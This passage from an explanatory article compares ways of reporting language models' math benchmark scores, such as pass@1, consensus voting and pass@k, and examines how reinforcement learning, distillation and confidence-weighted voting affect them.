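The obvious remedy is to test models on more problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* combines the 2025 AIME with problems from HMMT, another student competition, and two years of mock AIME exams. It uses only evaluations run by Epoch AI or the independent site MathArena, so the companies' choices of settings don't affect the scores. On this composite, Grok 4 scored 88%, compared with 85% for the previous leaders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

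### Other ways of reporting

MathArena poses each question to each model four times and shows whether the model got it right every time, sometimes or never. This distinguishes a model that solves the same half of the problems on every attempt from one that solves each problem half the time, although both have a pass@1 of 50%.

Four attempts at each problem can be scored in different ways. Data Phoenix treats MathArena's accuracy figure as an average over single attempts, while Lemmata describes it as the share of problems that a model got right all four times. Lemmata's version is much stricter. A model that solves each problem 90% of the time would average 90%, but would get all four attempts right on only 66% of the problems.

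o3-mini's 86.6% is more likely an average than a four-out-of-four score. A model can't solve a larger share of problems on all four attempts than it solves on average, so a four-out-of-four score of 86.6% would imply a pass@1 at least that high. OpenAI's own figure for o3-mini on that exam is 86.5%.

By 2026, similar disputes concerned reasoning effort. *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (Owen, 2026) describes xAI's model card, which lists Grok 4.6 at "high" effort beside competitors at "max". This time the mismatch puts xAI's own model at a disadvantage, and footnotes disclose it. The 26% and 88% come from two versions of a benchmark of computer tasks, Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 2.1, and people who repeated the figures often left out the version number. The effort setting may have mattered much less. On a separate coding benchmark, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% at "high" and 70.8%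 at the next level up.

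## What does a consensus score show about what a model can do?

A consensus score shows on how many problems a model's most common answer, over many attempts, is correct. That answer can be correct even if most of the attempts are wrong, so the score doesn't show that the model solves those problems reliably. It is disputed whether the score measures the model's own ability.

### The case for counting it

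The best argument for counting a consensus score as something the model can do is that voting adds no outside knowledge. OpenAI raised o1's score from 74% to 83% without retraining it or using an answer key to choose the answers. Someone who knew no mathematics could take R1's 64 samples for each problem on the 2024 AIME, count the final answers, submit the most common one for each problem and get 26 right. The argument doesn't apply to pass@64, which depends on the answer key.

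The usual reply is that a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a second model to check the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model during training. After 180 training steps the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct answers still had flawed reasoning behind them. A vote would give that model full marks on those questions. So a consensus score is evidence that a model can reach the answers, and much weaker evidence that it could justify them. (The AIME has the same limitation for students, who hand in only a number.)

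### What 64 samples cost

Another objection is that cons@64 requires running the model 64 times, while most users run it once. If R1 uses about as many thinking tokens on AIME problems as on other competition problems, 8,793 per attempt, a vote among 64 samples uses roughly 563,000 tokens per problem. The whole exam would take 16.9 million tokens instead of 264,000, and R1 would get two more problems right. At OpenAI's December 2024 price for o1, $60 per million output tokens, 64 R1 samples would cost about $34 per problem, compared with 53 cents for one.

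Companies were already selling something similar to consensus scoring. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro, OpenAI's more expensive version of o1, generated several responses in parallel and selected the most common answer. Lambert guessed that o1 pro used about six samples, and expected most users to get between a single sample and a vote among ten.

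If that guess is right, the cost objection applies more to voting over 64 samples than to voting in general. Smaller votes also provide much of the benefit, since the distilled 32B model got about three-quarters of its gain from the first eight samples. But a company that sells a system that votes over six samples should publish its score with six samples.

### A 7B model level with o1

DeepSeek's distilled 7B model tied with o1 at 83.3% on cons@64, although it was 19 points behind on single samples. Critics can argue from this that the vote mostly measures consistency. A model only needs to give the right answer slightly more often than its most common wrong answer, and being more reliable than that doesn't raise its score.

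Consistency alone isn't enough for a high score, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to a problem 64 times scores zero on it. The tie could mean that the two models were equally able, that the exam was too coarse to separate them, or that both had reached a ceiling.

The two models tied at 25 correct answers partly because there was little room to score higher. The highest consensus score DeepSeek reported was 26, and R1 never found the right answer to three of the problems in 64 attempts. o1 scored 93%, or about 28 problems, with reranking, so 25 was not a hard limit, but even a much stronger model could have led by only a few problems.

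The exam also has too few problems to measure accuracy precisely. A model whose vote would be right on 75% of all problems of this kind has about a one-in-ten chance of getting exactly 25 out of 30, and so does a model whose vote would be right on 90%. For a model with a true rate of 83%, the chance is still only about one in five, so a score of 25 barely distinguishes the three.

Equal ability is the least likely explanation. On the AIME, o1 was much more likely than the distilled model to get a problem right in a single attempt. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled model scored 49.1% with single samples and o1 scored 77.3%, but that test depends more on scientific knowledge, so it doesn't settle which model is better at mathematics.

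### Voting in place of long reasoning

Voting may draw out ability that a model already has, but DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that more votes can't make up for weaker reasoning, pointing to how little voting helped GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's attempts at AIME problems were as long as its attempts at other competition problems, 64 of them used about 45,500 tokens, roughly as many as five attempts by R1. Yet GPT-4o scored 13.4% with voting, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt.

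A model can check a step, find an error and try a different approach within one long chain of thought, whereas separate samples can't build on one another. R1 also adjusts how long it works, using fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Voting with a fixed number of samples uses as many attempts on an easy problem as on a hard one.

DeepSeek recommends voting as a complement to long reasoning. Voting only identifies the answer a model gives most often, and longer reasoning can change what that answer is.

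### What reinforcement learning changes

Training can also change a model's most common answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

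*DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested a 7B model on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets before and after reinforcement learning and found that training raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. The researchers concluded that training had moved correct answers up among the model's likely responses without improving its "fundamental capabilities". They also suspected that their setup had limited the gains, because it used only questions from an earlier training stage and a simple sampling method.

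*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, came to a similar conclusion. It compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues used pass@k instead of majority voting because a vote can miss a correct answer that the model can produce.

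Guessing is a serious problem for that choice on the AIME. Someone picking at random from the thousand possible answers would have a 12% chance of getting the right one in 128 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. For the base model, five of the six problems they could judge had at least one properly reasoned solution, compared with four of six for the trained model. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

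Wen and colleagues replied by counting a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using an 8B model to check each solution several times. The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that included many physics problems. This is good evidence that guessing inflated the base model's AIME scores, but it comes from one pair of models and an imperfect checker.

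*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also reported that training helped when models were given many attempts. Its 7B model's advantage on the 2025 AIME shrank from 8.3 points at 8 attempts to 1.2 points at 128, which the researchers attributed to the small range of possible answers. On a programming benchmark, the trained model was still 5 points ahead at 128 attempts.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, September 2026) tested whether the reported reversals were statistically sound. Of nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one showed a reversal, and only narrowly. None did after correction for multiple tests. Token limits had also distorted the comparisons. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 31% of its attempts, and its trained version on 12%.

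Yang then ran four trained models and their base models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a 32,768-token limit and 128 samples per problem. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts | Reversal statistically supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
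| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The reversal is small and occurs in only some models. Yang traced it to the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. On these problems, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, which was often already the base model's most common mistake.

Training can have opposite effects on problems that a model initially solves equally often. The base model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

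Yang gives a formula for an idealized version of the training. If $p$ is the share of samples that are correct before training and $q$ the share afterwards, then

$$\operatorname{logit} q = \frac{1}{\tau}\operatorname{logit} p + h + \frac{1}{\lambda},$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are constants of the training. The term $h$ compares how concentrated the correct and incorrect samples are. When $1/\tau$ is greater than 1, a single dominant wrong answer makes $h$ strongly negative and can push $q$ towards zero. Scattered errors do much less harm.

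Voting also fails when a model's most common answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning seems to provide some of the benefit of voting in advance, by making the model more consistent on problems where the right answer was already competitive. On a few problems, it makes the model consistently wrong instead. Both effects leave less room for voting to improve the score, which may be why voting helped DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained 32B model less than its small distilled models.

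Distillation, or training on a stronger model's solutions, has a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled 7B model that tied with o1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation had apparently taught it correct approaches that it did not yet use consistently, and a vote is well suited to picking out the answers those approaches produce.

### Answers that can't be counted

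Voting works on multiple-choice questions as well as on problems with integer answers. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised an 8B model's score on GPQA Diamond from 62.8% to 72.5%. But it can't be applied directly to proofs or essays, where good answers rarely match.

Programs are an intermediate case. Two correct programs may look completely different, but a developer can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. With good tests, the developer doesn't need a vote and can find a working program even if only one sample in 64 produced it. A high cons@64 on the AIME is therefore poor evidence about how much repeated sampling would help with coding, and worse evidence about research or writing.

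The same distinction matters for risk evaluations. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) mostly used pass@1 but gave the models 12 attempts at hacking exercises, where an attacker knows when an attempt has worked. The card's text gives no consensus scores for the models and uses "consensus" for a baseline set by human experts.

### Better ways to choose from the same samples

By 2025 researchers were looking for ways to get more out of the same samples. Some trained a separate model to score solutions, as Wu and colleagues did with their checker. Others used the reasoning model's own confidence, which needs no extra training.

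Fu and colleagues' DeepConf method measures how strongly the model favors particular tokens as it writes. One version measures this confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens of each sample, keeps the most confident 10% of samples and weights their votes by confidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a pass@1 of 91.8% on the 2025 AIME. With 512 samples per problem, it scored 97.0% with a plain vote and 99.9% with this method.

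The filter doesn't always help. On the 2025 HMMT contest, it lowered the same model's score from 92.9% to 88.9%. It beat the plain vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test that Fu and colleagues list, and lost in the other three. Keeping only the most confident samples is risky when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding samples. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 samples and weighted them by average confidence, the scores hardly changed. A related method stops unpromising samples early, which cut token use by up to 84.7%.

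Later work has refined these signals. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a method that can weight each vote by the model's own rating of its answer, from 0 to 100. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses changes in confidence during a sample. It reports an average improvement of 5.4% over plain voting, but only 1.7% over the DeepConf filter described above.

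### Forecasting from consensus scores

A forecaster could follow pass@1, the score closest to what most users get, but the number of tokens in a single attempt can vary a lot between models. R1's attempts on competition problems were about 12 times as long as GPT-4o's, so a trend line through their pass@1 scores reflects both better reasoning and longer reasoning. Comparing scores at a fixed number of tokens would separate the two, but companies often don't report token counts.

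The best default is to report pass@1 with the average number of tokens used. Consensus scores can go on a second line to show what a buyer with a larger budget could get from the same model. Comparing a single-sample score with a later consensus score exaggerates progress, a mistake that the o3 and Grok 3 charts made easy.

A more ambitious use of one model's consensus score would be to predict the next model's pass@1. OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME allow a rough check.

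| Earlier model | Its cons@64 | Later model | Its pass@1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | o1-preview | 44.6 | +31.2 |
| o1-preview | 56.7 | o1 | 74.4 | +17.7 |
| o1 | 83.3 | o3-mini (high) | 87.3 | +4.0 |

As a prediction, the consensus score was too low in all three comparisons, by very different amounts. It was a minimum in these cases, but so few results, from one company during a period of rapid progress, can't show that it generally is. The shrinking differences don't show that the predictions improved, because scores near 100% leave little room for a large difference.

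Pass@k, by contrast, can overstate what training will achieve. When Yue and colleagues trained models with six reinforcement learning methods, pass@1 after training remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better training may close some of that gap. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training first for success in several attempts, and then for success in one, significantly improved pass@1. How much of the gap closes depends on the training method, so developers cannot predict it from a consensus score or pass@k.
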